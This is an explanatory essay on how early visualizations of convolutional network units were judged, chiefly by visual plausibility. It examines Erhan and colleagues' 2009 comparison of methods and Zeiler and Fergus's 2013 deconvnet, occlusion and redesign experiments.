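# Visual plausibility as the evaluation standard for early deep network visualizations

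## What a picture of a network unit is, and what could make it good

A feature visualization is an image made to show what some part of a neural network responds to. Neural networks took over much of computer vision after 2012. Training adjusts millions of numbers in a network until it gives mostly right answers, so even its builders cannot easily say what any of those numbers are for. Pictures were one way to find out. Vision researchers developed several methods for making them between 2009 and 2016, but were much slower to settle how to tell a good picture from a bad one.

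### Units, layers and pixels

A network consists of simple computing elements, or units. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, give the usual formula for one:

h = F(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

A unit takes in numbers x, multiplies each by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function F to produce its activation h. In most image networks of this period, F was max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives a score for each class of object, such as "keyboard" or "bell pepper".

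In a convolutional network, the weights of a layer form small filters. Each filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so its output is a map of where its pattern occurs. This map is called a channel, and because all its positions share one set of weights, researchers often treat the whole channel as a single unit. Pooling steps between the layers keep, for example, only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so later units draw on increasingly large parts of the image. In the network used in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), a unit after the fifth convolutional layer draws on a 195 by 195 pixel region of a 227 by 227 pixel image.

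Many of the best-known pictures come from AlexNet or a close copy of it. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet and used it to win the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The contest had 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. The correct class was missing from AlexNet's five highest-scoring guesses for 16.4% of test images. This measure is called top-5 error, and the runner-up's was 26.1%.

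Each of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer is an 11 by 11 by 3 block of numbers, the same shape as a tiny colour image, so anyone can display it by rescaling the numbers to brightness values. The resulting images are mostly slanted edges and pairs of opposing colours. There is also a mathematical reason to trust them. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, and as Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) point out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, the patch that makes this sum largest, among all patches of a given overall strength, is proportional to the filter itself. An image of the filter therefore also shows which patch activates the unit most strongly.

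Neither convenience holds in the second layer. A filter there has weights for the channels below it, and there may be 96 of these, compared with three in a colour image, so the weights do not form an image. Adding up the first-layer filters in proportion to the second-layer weights does give an image, but it leaves out the nonlinear function, which can matter a great deal. Suppose an image has two pixels, p on the left and q on the right. One first-layer unit computes max(0, p − q) and another computes max(0, q − p). A second-layer unit adds the two, so its activation is the difference in brightness between the pixels, whichever is brighter, and it detects edges. But the two filters, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), add up to (0, 0), which is a blank image.

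Researchers can still compute a deep unit's gradient with respect to the pixels. This is a list of numbers, one for each colour value in the image, giving the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. Training uses the same calculation to find how the network's error depends on each weight. To make a picture, researchers hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the image instead. For an active first-layer unit, the gradient is simply the filter. For a deeper unit, it depends on the image. In the two-pixel case, it is (1, −1) when the left pixel is brighter and (−1, 1) when the right one is. A gradient therefore describes a unit's behaviour close to one particular image and may describe it badly elsewhere.

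### Three families of picture

Activation maximization makes an image from scratch. The method starts from random noise, computes the gradient of one unit's activation, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a is the activation, and η is a step size that the researcher picks by trial. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) maximized the "bell pepper" output of a copy of AlexNet with nothing else guiding the search. They got fine-grained noise, which the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would. For this reason nearly everyone adds a regularizer, a penalty or processing step (such as blurring) that steers the search toward some kinds of image. Every regularizer rests on an image prior, an assumption about what images normally look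 like.

A second family consists of projections, which start from a photograph and one activation it caused, then work back through the layers to the pixels to show which structures in the photograph were responsible. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the deconvnet for this purpose in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It runs the network's operations in reverse. The plain gradient gives a saliency map, a picture of the pixels that most affect an output. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels. According to Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, these techniques differ mainly in how they pass values back through the rectifying and convolutional layers. All of them retain something of the photograph. Zeiler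 and Fergus note that their reconstructions resemble small pieces of the original image, so a projection made from a picture of a dog is already more likely to look like a dog.

In the remaining family of methods, the researcher runs a large collection of existing photographs through the network and displays those that excite a unit most. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* reports doing this with about 10 million image regions, sorting them by activation and showing the top 16 for each unit. These images always look natural because they are real photographs, so their naturalness is no evidence about the unit. Their weakness is ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. The top few images can also miss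 part of what a unit responds to. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, describe a channel whose top nine images all suggested that it responded to dog faces. The channel also responded to flowers on a blanket, although none of the nine images contained a flower. Synthesized images for the same channel partly showed the flowers.

That example is a reason to use several families side by side, as the software of Yosinski and colleagues did. There is also an argument in principle for synthesis. *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, holds that optimization separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them in photographs. The argument is weaker when the search relies on a strong image prior, because it is then unclear whether a feature in the image comes from the network,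 the prior, or both, as Nguyen and colleagues concede about their own work.

Yosinski and colleagues instead divide the methods by whether they need a dataset, and Grün and colleagues put methods that alter the input in a separate class. One such method is to cover part of a photograph and measure how far an activation falls, which serves more to check a picture of a unit than to produce one.

### Four tests

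A picture is visually plausible if a person recognizes something in it, or at least finds it sharp and natural. This is the easiest quality to check, because it takes only a glance, and there is an obvious reason to care about it, since a picture that nobody can understand explains nothing.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process inside the model. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction also applies to images. A picture of a unit is faithful to the extent that what it shows is what drives the unit's activation.

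A picture of a unit can be easy to recognize and still misrepresent what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds only to ripples on water. Photographs of rippling water often include boats, and a visualization method with a prior learned from photographs produces a crisp rowing boat on a lake. Everyone who sees the picture recognizes a boat, so the researchers label the unit a boat detector. But painting the boat out of the image leaves the activation unchanged, and keeping the boat while replacing the lake with sand reduces the activation to zero.

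The bell pepper noise has the opposite problem. It accurately shows a pattern that strongly excites the network's "bell pepper" unit, but it is of no use to a viewer.

It took an intervention to expose the mistake, which no one could have found just by looking at the rowing boat. Jacovi and Goldberg use similar reasoning to draw a strict rule that human opinion of an interpretation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the interpretation. The rule still allows people to carry out interventions, such as painting out the boat, but it excludes the most common form of evidence in the early literature, a page of images with the remark that they look meaningful.

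Faithfulness is also harder to measure than the definition suggests. Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly, so researchers measure stand-ins for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Faithfulness is a matter of degree as well. Yosinski's network takes more than 150,000 numbers as input, and one picture of a unit must leave out most of what the unit does with them. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every interpretation method to fail somewhere for this reason, and ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no judgment. It would be unfair to expect the early pictures to be perfectly faithful when no method is.

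Recognizability and faithfulness can conflict. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that searching for activation alone produces noise, while searching for natural appearance alone produces generic images unrelated to the unit. They instead look for the set of images that most resembles ordinary photographs while keeping average activation at or above a chosen level. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies activation maximization to a model of brain responses, still relies on visual judgment. For a face-selective region, the cleanest face was not the image with the highest activation, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection. This is a reasonable way to get a legible figure, but the figure is then legible partly because of how its images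 were chosen.

A picture might also be useful if it helps a person predict what the network will do. The experimenter shows someone the picture and a new photograph, then asks whether the unit will respond strongly or which class the network will choose. Unlike a judgment of how the picture looks, this prediction can be wrong, but it still doesn't test whether the picture is faithful to the network. Someone who mistakes a water detector for a boat detector will predict well on photographs where nearly every boat is afloat, and badly on photographs of boats on land. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more extreme hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights contain no information about how the system reached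 its answers. How much a prediction experiment proves therefore depends on whether its photographs separate things that usually occur together.

Finally, a picture might help someone build a better network. Zeiler and Fergus reported that they saw defects in pictures of the first two layers of AlexNet's design, changed the filters, and got a lower error. For an engineer, this may be the only test that matters, and its result is a number that does not depend on taste. But the result is indirect evidence about the picture, because a change can improve a network for reasons other than the one that suggested it. A picture can also be accurate without suggesting any improvement.

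By 2018, Hadji and Wildes had called the subjective reading of visualizations a major limitation, noting that it typically rested on visual inspection by the people who had invented the method. *Deep Nets* (2018), a critical paper on what such networks had done for the study of vision, described the studies by Zeiler and Fergus and by Yosinski and colleagues as encouraging but "fairly impressionistic". But Zeiler and Fergus did not rely on impressions alone. They measured the effect of covering parts of images and tested their redesigned network on the ImageNet benchmark. The complaint therefore has to be checked for each paper from 2009 to 2016, by asking which of the four tests the researchers applied and, if they applied only the first, whether they accepted a good-looking picture in place of the other three.

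## Erhan and colleagues 2009, three methods compared without an objective measure

In June 2009, Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal published a technical report comparing three ways to picture what units above a network's first layer have learned. One was activation maximization, which Nguyen and colleagues credit them with introducing under that name. Erhan's group acknowledged that it had no way to score the results and ranked the methods by how the pictures looked.

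The group trained two kinds of small, non-convolutional networks without labels, one layer at a time. A deep belief network learns which images are probable and can run in reverse to generate new ones. A stacked denoising auto-encoder learns to restore inputs from corrupted copies. The training images were 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits from an enlarged version of MNIST and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images.

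### Three routes from a unit to a picture

Activation maximization looks for the image

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's weighted sum before the nonlinear function, and ‖x‖, the norm of the image, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The search needs a limit on the norm because doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum of a first-layer unit, apart from its constant, so the norm would otherwise grow indefinitely. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average norm of the training images. They rescaled the image to this norm after every step of the search and stopped when the activation barely rose.

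A similar idea had appeared earlier in theoretical neuroscience. In *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) computed the image of fixed norm that maximizes the output of model neurons whose output depends only on pixel values and products of two pixel values. For such functions, an efficient search is certain to find the best image. There is no such guarantee for a deep network, where gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves even though a quite different image would produce a higher output.

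The second method, sampling, holds one unit of a deep belief network at 1, runs the network in reverse to generate many images, and averages them. The third sums the filters of the layer below, weighting each by its connection to the unit. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng had done this two years earlier in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*.

Under special conditions the methods agree. If nearly all the generated images look alike, their average is close to the image that maximizes the activation. The link with the sum of filters comes from the gradient. The units in these networks used a smooth nonlinear function that keeps every activation between 0 and 1. For a second-layer unit, the gradient is

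∂h/∂x = Σ vₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) wₖ

where wₖ is the k-th first-layer filter, sₖ is that filter's activation, and vₖ is its connection to the unit. When every sₖ is near one half, the factor sₖ(1 − sₖ) is about one quarter throughout, and the gradient points along the plain weighted sum of filters. When some activations are close to 0 or 1, their filters drop out of the gradient and the two pictures can differ.

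### Settings and a ranking chosen by eye

Adding up filters requires choosing how many to include. Erhan and colleagues knew of no automatic way to choose, and they warned that keeping only the few strongest could give a misleading picture. They used 100, which they called the "(subjective) optimal" number. They therefore tuned this method by eye before comparing it with the other two, also by eye. The tuning probably didn't put the method at a disadvantage, since they would have picked the number that made its pictures look best.

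A second choice concerned the digits, whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1. The group tried keeping the synthesized images within the same limits but dropped the restriction because it gave worse results. They reported this in a footnote without explaining what "worse" meant. Lower activation would have been a poor reason to drop the restriction, since a restriction can never raise the maximum. For example, among images of norm 1, the best input for the two-pixel unit whose activation is the difference in brightness between the pixels is (0.71, −0.71), with an activation of 1.41. If both pixels must also lie between 0 and 1, the best input is (1, 0), with an activation of 1. The group probably meant that the restricted images looked less clear.

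The group argued that they wanted something like a filter, which need not be a possible input. That is reasonable for a first-layer unit, whose filter normally contains negative weights. For a deeper unit, it carries a risk that Berkes and Wiskott had already described. The best image may be an artificial input that pushes the unit into an unusual state, while quite different images activate the unit in practice. They said one sign of this is a response to the best image far outside the unit's normal range. Erhan and colleagues do not report comparing their units' responses with the normal range.

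Erhan and colleagues ranked the methods only on second-layer units of a deep belief network trained on digits. The averaged samples almost always looked like a digit, or like two digits on top of each other. Activation maximization gave sharper patterns, and the sums of filters showed only parts of what it found. Erhan and colleagues wrote that they lacked an objective measure for comparing the methods, but that activation maximization seemed visually "more interesting".

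Erhan and colleagues preferred the fragments even though the samples looked more like real digits. They argued that a generated digit reflects all the units that took part in generating it, so a fragment may be a more accurate picture of one unit's contribution. This claim about faithfulness is plausible, but they did not test it.

A fair measure was hard to find, because activation maximization would by construction win any comparison of the activations that the pictures produce. Lee and colleagues had compared their network's units with neurons. They showed the network drawings of two lines meeting at an angle, which neuroscientists had earlier shown to macaques while recording from V2, the second stage of visual processing in the cortex. Angles near 90 degrees drew the strongest response from 22% of the macaque neurons, 17% of the network's units and 2% of the units in a standard deep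 belief network. For four units, they also compared the picture with the responses, and each unit responded most when the lines of the drawing matched the strongest filters in its picture. Four examples are few, but this comparison tests whether a picture predicts a unit's response to a new image. The pictures came from the sum-of-filters method, which the Montreal group ranked below its own.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues proposed another numerical test the same year in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They observed that researchers had difficulty evaluating learned features except by using them in a classifier. They scored a unit by dividing how often it fires on slightly changed versions of its preferred inputs, such as neighbouring frames of a video, by how often it fires on random inputs. The score does not depend on any picture of the unit, so it could not have shown which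 of three pictures was best.

### Nine random starts

In the first of two checks on activation maximization, Erhan and colleagues repeated the search from nine random images for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were similar. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have many separate peaks. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these units tend to have one dominant peak.

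The check makes it unlikely that a picture is an accident of its starting point, but it doesn't show how much else excites the unit. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, show why with a model of a complex cell, a kind of neuron that responds to stripes of a certain width and direction wherever they fall. The model cell's response stays above 80% of its maximum for every position of the stripes, but it is slightly stronger at one position than at the rest. In four of six runs, the search reached that position. A simple cell, which responds to stripes in one position only, would produce the same kind of picture.

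Cadena and colleagues then searched for several images at once, rewarding differences among them. In one layer of VGG-19, a later convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this increased the smallest difference between any two images by at least twofold and up to a hundredfold, while reducing activation by no more than 10%. The result shows that agreement among restarts cannot rule out such hidden variety, though it does not show that the Montreal units had it, since those networks were of another kind. Cadena and colleagues also relied on visual judgment, because they set the strength of their image prior by inspecting the images.

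Others had made the objection much earlier. Stanford University's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, a web page that accompanied a 2010 paper, pointed out that a unit's best image is only a single image, and offered short videos of the changes that reduce the unit's activation least. The Montreal group also conceded the point in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010), which says that one image per unit does not adequately represent a nonlinear feature because it omits the set of patterns that excite the unit.

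### The selectivity matrix

For the second check, Erhan and colleagues fed every finished pattern back into the network and recorded every unit's activation in a grid, with a row for each pattern and a column for each unit. They rescaled the columns so units that respond to almost everything would not dominate, and displayed the grid as an image. The strongest values lay on the diagonal, which pairs each pattern with the unit it was made for. They took this as a sign that the patterns were mostly specific to their units.

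Part of that result follows from the method. All the patterns have the same norm, and the search for unit 5's pattern looks for the image of that norm that activates unit 5 most. If the search succeeded, no other unit's pattern can activate unit 5 more. The check was still useful because a weak diagonal would have revealed a failed search, but most of the information is in the margin between the diagonal value and the others in its column. If unit 5 had an activation of 0.90 for its own pattern and 0.85 for unit 6's, the diagonal value would still be higher, but the pattern would hardly distinguish the two units. The contrast in the published grid suggests that the margins were larger than this, although Erhan and colleagues do not quantify it.

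The grid also contains only synthetic patterns, so it cannot show whether the real digits that excite unit 5 look anything like its picture. The group had considered displaying those digits but set the idea aside because they did not know how many to keep for each unit, or how to work out what the chosen digits had in common. The digits would still have been useful for comparison with the synthesized pattern.

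Neither check shows that a tidy pattern results from training. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues at Stanford University report that units with random weights can also have best images that look like regular stripes. They explain that certain convolutional networks with pooling favour particular stripe widths before any training. The Montreal networks had neither convolution nor pooling, so this explanation may not apply to them. The 2010 Montreal paper provides some evidence that training matters, because the same method gave much less interpretable pictures for the second and third layers of networks that had skipped the unlabelled training stage, although those networks had still been trained with labels.

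Researchers could already compare such results with chance, as Berkes and Wiskott had done. They looked for changes to a model neuron's best image that barely affected its response, and compared the results with 50,000 values from random functions matched to the same image data. Only 28% of the candidates were statistically significant.

### Deceptive filters and larger patches

The first layer of the deep belief network trained on natural image patches lacked the small, clean edge detectors that researchers expected from a good model of natural images, and that the auto-encoder did learn. Erhan and colleagues had chosen this network for its low reconstruction error, meaning that it reproduced its input accurately. Other researchers had obtained edge-like filters from the same type of model, but in the Montreal experiments the networks with such filters never had the lowest error. Activation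 maximization on the second layer did reveal edge-like patterns and regular stripes. "Appearances can be deceiving", the group wrote, since the first layer alone might have led them to dismiss the model.

Erhan and colleagues selected the network on a numerical measure despite an unattractive picture, so their standard was not purely visual. But a further set of pictures persuaded them that the network had learned something interesting. The invariance score of Goodfellow and colleagues suggests how misleading appearance can be here. Among their single-layer networks, the best edge detectors scored 32.41, while a network trained without regularization, a condition that tended to produce fine-grained, noisy filters, still scored 25.88.

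Activation maximization and sampling both failed when Erhan and colleagues enlarged the natural image patches from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels. The search no longer settled on a single best pattern, and the sampled images varied so much that their average meant nothing to a viewer. The group suspected that both methods had worked earlier only because digits and tiny patches are so simple, and they doubted that a higher unit would have a simple picture for larger images. Their main finding, one dominant pattern per unit, is therefore confined to very small images. The failure also fits Zeiler and Fergus's later complaint that activation maximization needs a carefully chosen starting image.

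The group hoped that convolutional networks would make good pictures possible again at larger sizes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) traces the method from the Montreal report to Le and colleagues, who used it in 2012 to visualize their "cat neuron". The paper then applies the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

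## Zeiler and Fergus 2013, pictures checked by occlusion and accuracy

Activation maximization had stopped giving clear pictures once the Montreal group's patches reached 20 by 20 pixels. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University wanted pictures of the units in networks like AlexNet, which take in 224 by 224 pixel photographs. They worked back from photographs instead of searching for an input that maximized a unit's activation. Zeiler and Fergus published two versions. The 2013 version, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, includes an experiment on dog faces that the 2014 conference version omits, and it reaches its best accuracy in a different way.

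### From one activation back to the pixels

The network first processes a photograph as usual. The researcher then picks one activation, such as the strongest in a layer-5 channel, and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. The deconvnet maps the remaining activation back to the pixels by applying the same three operations at each layer.

The first is unpooling. Pooling discards all but the largest value in each region, but Zeiler and Fergus record where each maximum was in what they call "switches". Suppose a region held the values 1, 5, 2 and 0, and pooling kept the 5. On the way back, the deconvnet takes the value from the layer above, puts it where the 5 was, and fills the other three places with zeros.

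Rectification then sets negative values to zero, because activations in the original network are never negative. Finally, filtering maps the values to the layer below by placing a copy of the filter at each position, multiplying it by the value there, and adding the copies where they overlap. The first layer's filters produce a result with the shape of a colour image. The deconvnet needs no training because it reuses the network's own filters.

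Zeiler and Fergus note that the procedure is close to computing the gradient of the chosen activation. The main difference is in the rectification. The gradient passes a signal back through a unit only if the photograph activated that unit, whereas the deconvnet passes back only positive signals, whether or not the unit was active.

The two-pixel edge detector described earlier shows how this can go wrong. If the left pixel is 3 and the right pixel is 1, the two first-layer units have activations of 2 and 0, and the second-layer unit has an activation of 2. Going backward, the deconvnet gives the value 2 to both first-layer units, including the inactive one, and adds 2 × (1, −1) to 2 × (−1, 1). The result is (0, 0), a blank picture. The gradient's rule would block the inactive unit and give (2, −2), which correctly shows the edge. This toy network has no pooling, and in a real one the pooling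 switches supply some of the missing information about the photograph.

Zeiler and Fergus also tried the rule that yields the gradient, but they report in a footnote that they dropped it because its pictures were "significantly less clear". They therefore settled a central part of the method by eye. Pixel values in a deconvnet picture are harder to interpret than the gradient, which has an exact meaning.

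The switches, which record the pooling locations, are another difficulty because they come from the photograph and not from the chosen activation. Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), reports that a smaller network's reconstruction of a horse lost almost all its structure when the pooling locations were picked uniformly at random. In later tests, deconvnet pictures depended heavily on the switches and little on the chosen unit.

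### Nine pictures per channel

The main figure shows a random selection of channels in layers 2 to 5, so Zeiler and Fergus could not have picked only the most attractive ones. For each channel, they took the nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation photographs, projected each one separately, and printed the results beside the photograph patches that caused them.

Zeiler and Fergus read the pictures as a hierarchy. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh and text. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses.

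One layer-5 channel was less obvious. Its nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed mainly the grass in the background, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the channel responds to grass and not to the objects in front of it. The projections suggested something that the patches alone did not make plain, but the conclusion still rests on visual inspection. Grass would also appear in the projections if the channel responded to any fine green texture. Measuring the activation after recolouring the grass, or replacing it with green carpet, would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Zeiler and Fergus report no such test for this channel.

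The earlier version also contains a remark that fits badly with this reading. Zeiler and Fergus write that little background appears in the pictures from layers 4 and 5 "since it is irrelevant to predicting the class". They had not tested this explanation either, and a channel for background grass is an exception to it. The conference version omits the remark but still includes the grass channel.

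Measurements supported two of the broader readings, that later layers respond more stably and that they separate objects better. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs, and found that small changes greatly altered the activations in layer 1 but had much less effect in layer 7. They also trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations for photographs from Caltech-256, a separate collection. Accuracy rose from 24.6% with layer 1 to 65.6% with layer 5 and 71.7% with layer 7. Neither experiment used the pictures, so neither shows what any particular channel responds to.

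### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus checked the pictures directly by moving a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they recorded the total activation of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph, the network's probability for the correct class, and its most probable class.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the deconvnet picture for the strongest channel showed the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the channel's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian" both fell. When the face was hidden but the ball was visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the picture "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and that the experiment validated their other pictures.

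The experiment is an intervention, like painting out the boat in the earlier example, and it could have failed. If the channel had been responding to something elsewhere in the photograph, covering the face would have made no difference. But covering regions with a square reveals much more about where the important structure is than about what it is. An ordinary crop around the dog's face would have passed the same test. The result therefore gives no particular support to the details that distinguish a deconvnet picture from a crop, such as the exaggerated eyes and noses that Zeiler and Fergus point out in their figure.

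There is also little evidence for a general claim. The conference version shows three photographs and the earlier version shows four, always with the strongest channel of layer 5. Zeiler and Fergus report no success rate for a larger sample. Layers 2 to 5 of their network have 1,280 channels in total, and a method that works for the strongest channel in a few photographs may not work as well for the others.

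Grey squares can also mislead a network themselves. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that hiding any small part of an image can make convolutional networks give a wrong answer based on the shape of the hidden area. In an example reproduced in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a later convolutional network classified a partly masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. A fall in the probability of the correct class might therefore be a reaction to the square itself. The 2013 experiment partly guards against this by placing the same square at every position. The network still answered "Pomeranian" for most positions, so the square alone did not cause the errors at the others.

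The other two photographs in the conference version show why a picture of one channel may not explain a classification. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest channel responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph of an Afghan hound, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the classification depended on the dog. Someone who saw only the pictures might well have guessed that the text and faces determined the classifications. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many channels, and they acknowledge that showing one activation at a time is a general shortcoming of their method.

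### Five dogs

The experiment that appears only in the earlier version and the thesis asks whether the network treats, say, the left eye of one dog as corresponding to the left eye of another. Nothing in the design of a convolutional network requires this. Zeiler and Fergus took five randomly drawn photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each. For photograph i, they computed the change in a layer's activations,

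εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

where xᵢ is the list of activations for the original photograph and x̃ᵢ the list for the masked one. They kept only the sign of each entry and measured how often the signs disagreed between each pair of dogs. A low score means that hiding the part changes the activations in a similar way from dog to dog.

| Layer | Random region | Nose | Left eye | Right eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
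| 5 | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 |
| 7 | 0.073 ± 0.014 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |

In layer 5, the eyes score clearly lower than random regions. The nose also scores lower, but its range overlaps with that of the random regions. In layer 7, there is no real difference. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that layer 5 establishes "some degree of correspondence" between parts, which is suitably modest given that the test used five photographs.

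The comparison with random regions may not control for position. Left eyes tend to lie in similar places in frontal photographs, and layer 5 retains information about position. If the random masks fell in different places on different dogs, they would have disturbed different entries of the list, which alone would have raised the scores. Masking the same arbitrary spot on every dog, such as a patch of cheek, would have been a better control. The gap disappears in layer 7, as one would expect if shared position had produced it. Zeiler suggests in the thesis that this is partly because layer 7 lacks the spatial layout of layer 5.

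Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) soon ran a much larger test in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, which describes the evidence from Zeiler and Fergus as "heuristic visualizations" that suggest a coarse ability to locate things. They used photographs of 20 kinds of object on which people had marked points such as eyes and noses, and trained simple classifiers to name a marked point from the activations at that position. Classifiers using layer 4 of a network almost identical to AlexNet averaged 56% accuracy, compared with 51% for the best version of SIFT, a hand-designed description of image patches. For dogs, the figures were 51% and 38%. The network therefore carries information about parts, although the five dogs in Zeiler and Fergus's experiment were not enough to establish it. Their experiment also used no deconvnet pictures, so it tested the network rather than the visualization method.

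### Smaller filters and a finer stride

Finally, Zeiler and Fergus checked whether the pictures could help someone build a better network. They found two problems in the first two layers of AlexNet's design. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and the second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely.

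Zeiler and Fergus blamed the aliasing on the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves between positions. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4. If an image contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a filter applied at every fourth pixel lands one pixel earlier in the stripe pattern each time. Its outputs therefore repeat only every 20 pixels, as if the stripes were four times as wide. With a stride of 2, the samples are close enough together to recover the true spacing.

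Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The second-layer pictures became cleaner and, more importantly by their own account, top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% for their replication of AlexNet to 16.5% for a single network of the new design. That is about 800 fewer mistakes on 50,000 images, too many to explain by chance in which images were in the set.

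The cause of the improvement is less clear. Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and the stride together and did not report results for either change alone. They also raised the stride of the second layer to 2 and used full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had sparse ones because its builders had split it across two graphics processors. During training, they noticed that a few first-layer filters dominated the others, so they scaled back any filter whose weights grew too large. They call this step crucial but do not report an error rate without it.

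The conference version also doesn't compare the changes guided by pictures with an equal effort to improve the network without them. The earlier version allows a rough comparison, because in it Zeiler and Fergus tried removing layers or changing their sizes while keeping the 11 by 11 filters and the stride of 4. Enlarging layers 3 to 5 from 384, 384 and 256 channels to 512, 1,024 and 512 gave almost the same gain as the changes guided by pictures.

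| Network | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|
| Replication of AlexNet | 18.1% |
| Larger layers 3–5, original filters and stride | 16.4% |
| Smaller filters and finer stride | 16.5% |
| Smaller filters, finer stride and larger layers 3–5 | 16.0% |

Trial and error with layer sizes therefore did as well as diagnosis from pictures. However, Zeiler and Fergus report that the network redesigned using the pictures took about 12 days to train, compared with about 24 for the enlarged one. The last row also suggests that the two improvements partly add up.

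Other researchers adopted the smaller stride, but their results do not isolate its effect. In *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues trained several networks with the same procedure. Top-5 error was 16.7% for a network with 11 by 11 filters and a stride of 4, and 13.7% for one with 7 by 7 filters and a stride of 2. But the second network also had 50% more filters in its first layer and twice as many channels in layers 3 to 5. In *OverFeat* (2013), which Fergus co-wrote, Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues justify a smaller stride without referring to pictures, saying that a larger one is faster but "will hurt accuracy". Errors were falling quickly in any case. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists 14.8% for a combination of six networks by Zeiler and Fergus, 11.7% for the best 2013 entry trained without outside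 data, and 7.3% for its own team's 2014 entry.

The lower error is still good evidence that the pictures were useful, since Zeiler and Fergus changed the network because of what they saw in them and the network improved. It is weaker evidence that they had understood the fault, because halving the stride also makes the first layer compute its filters at four times as many positions. If the aliasing was harmless and the extra detail produced the whole gain, the error would have fallen by just as much. They could have separated the two explanations by blurring the finest patterns before sampling while keeping the stride at 4.

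The result is even weaker evidence for the interpretations that played no part in the redesign. Zeiler and Fergus changed the first two layers because of what they saw there, and the layer-5 channel they had linked to grass did not affect that change. The network's error would still have been 16.5% if that channel actually responded to any green texture.

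## Whether random directions look as meaningful as units, from Szegedy 2013 to Network Dissection 2017

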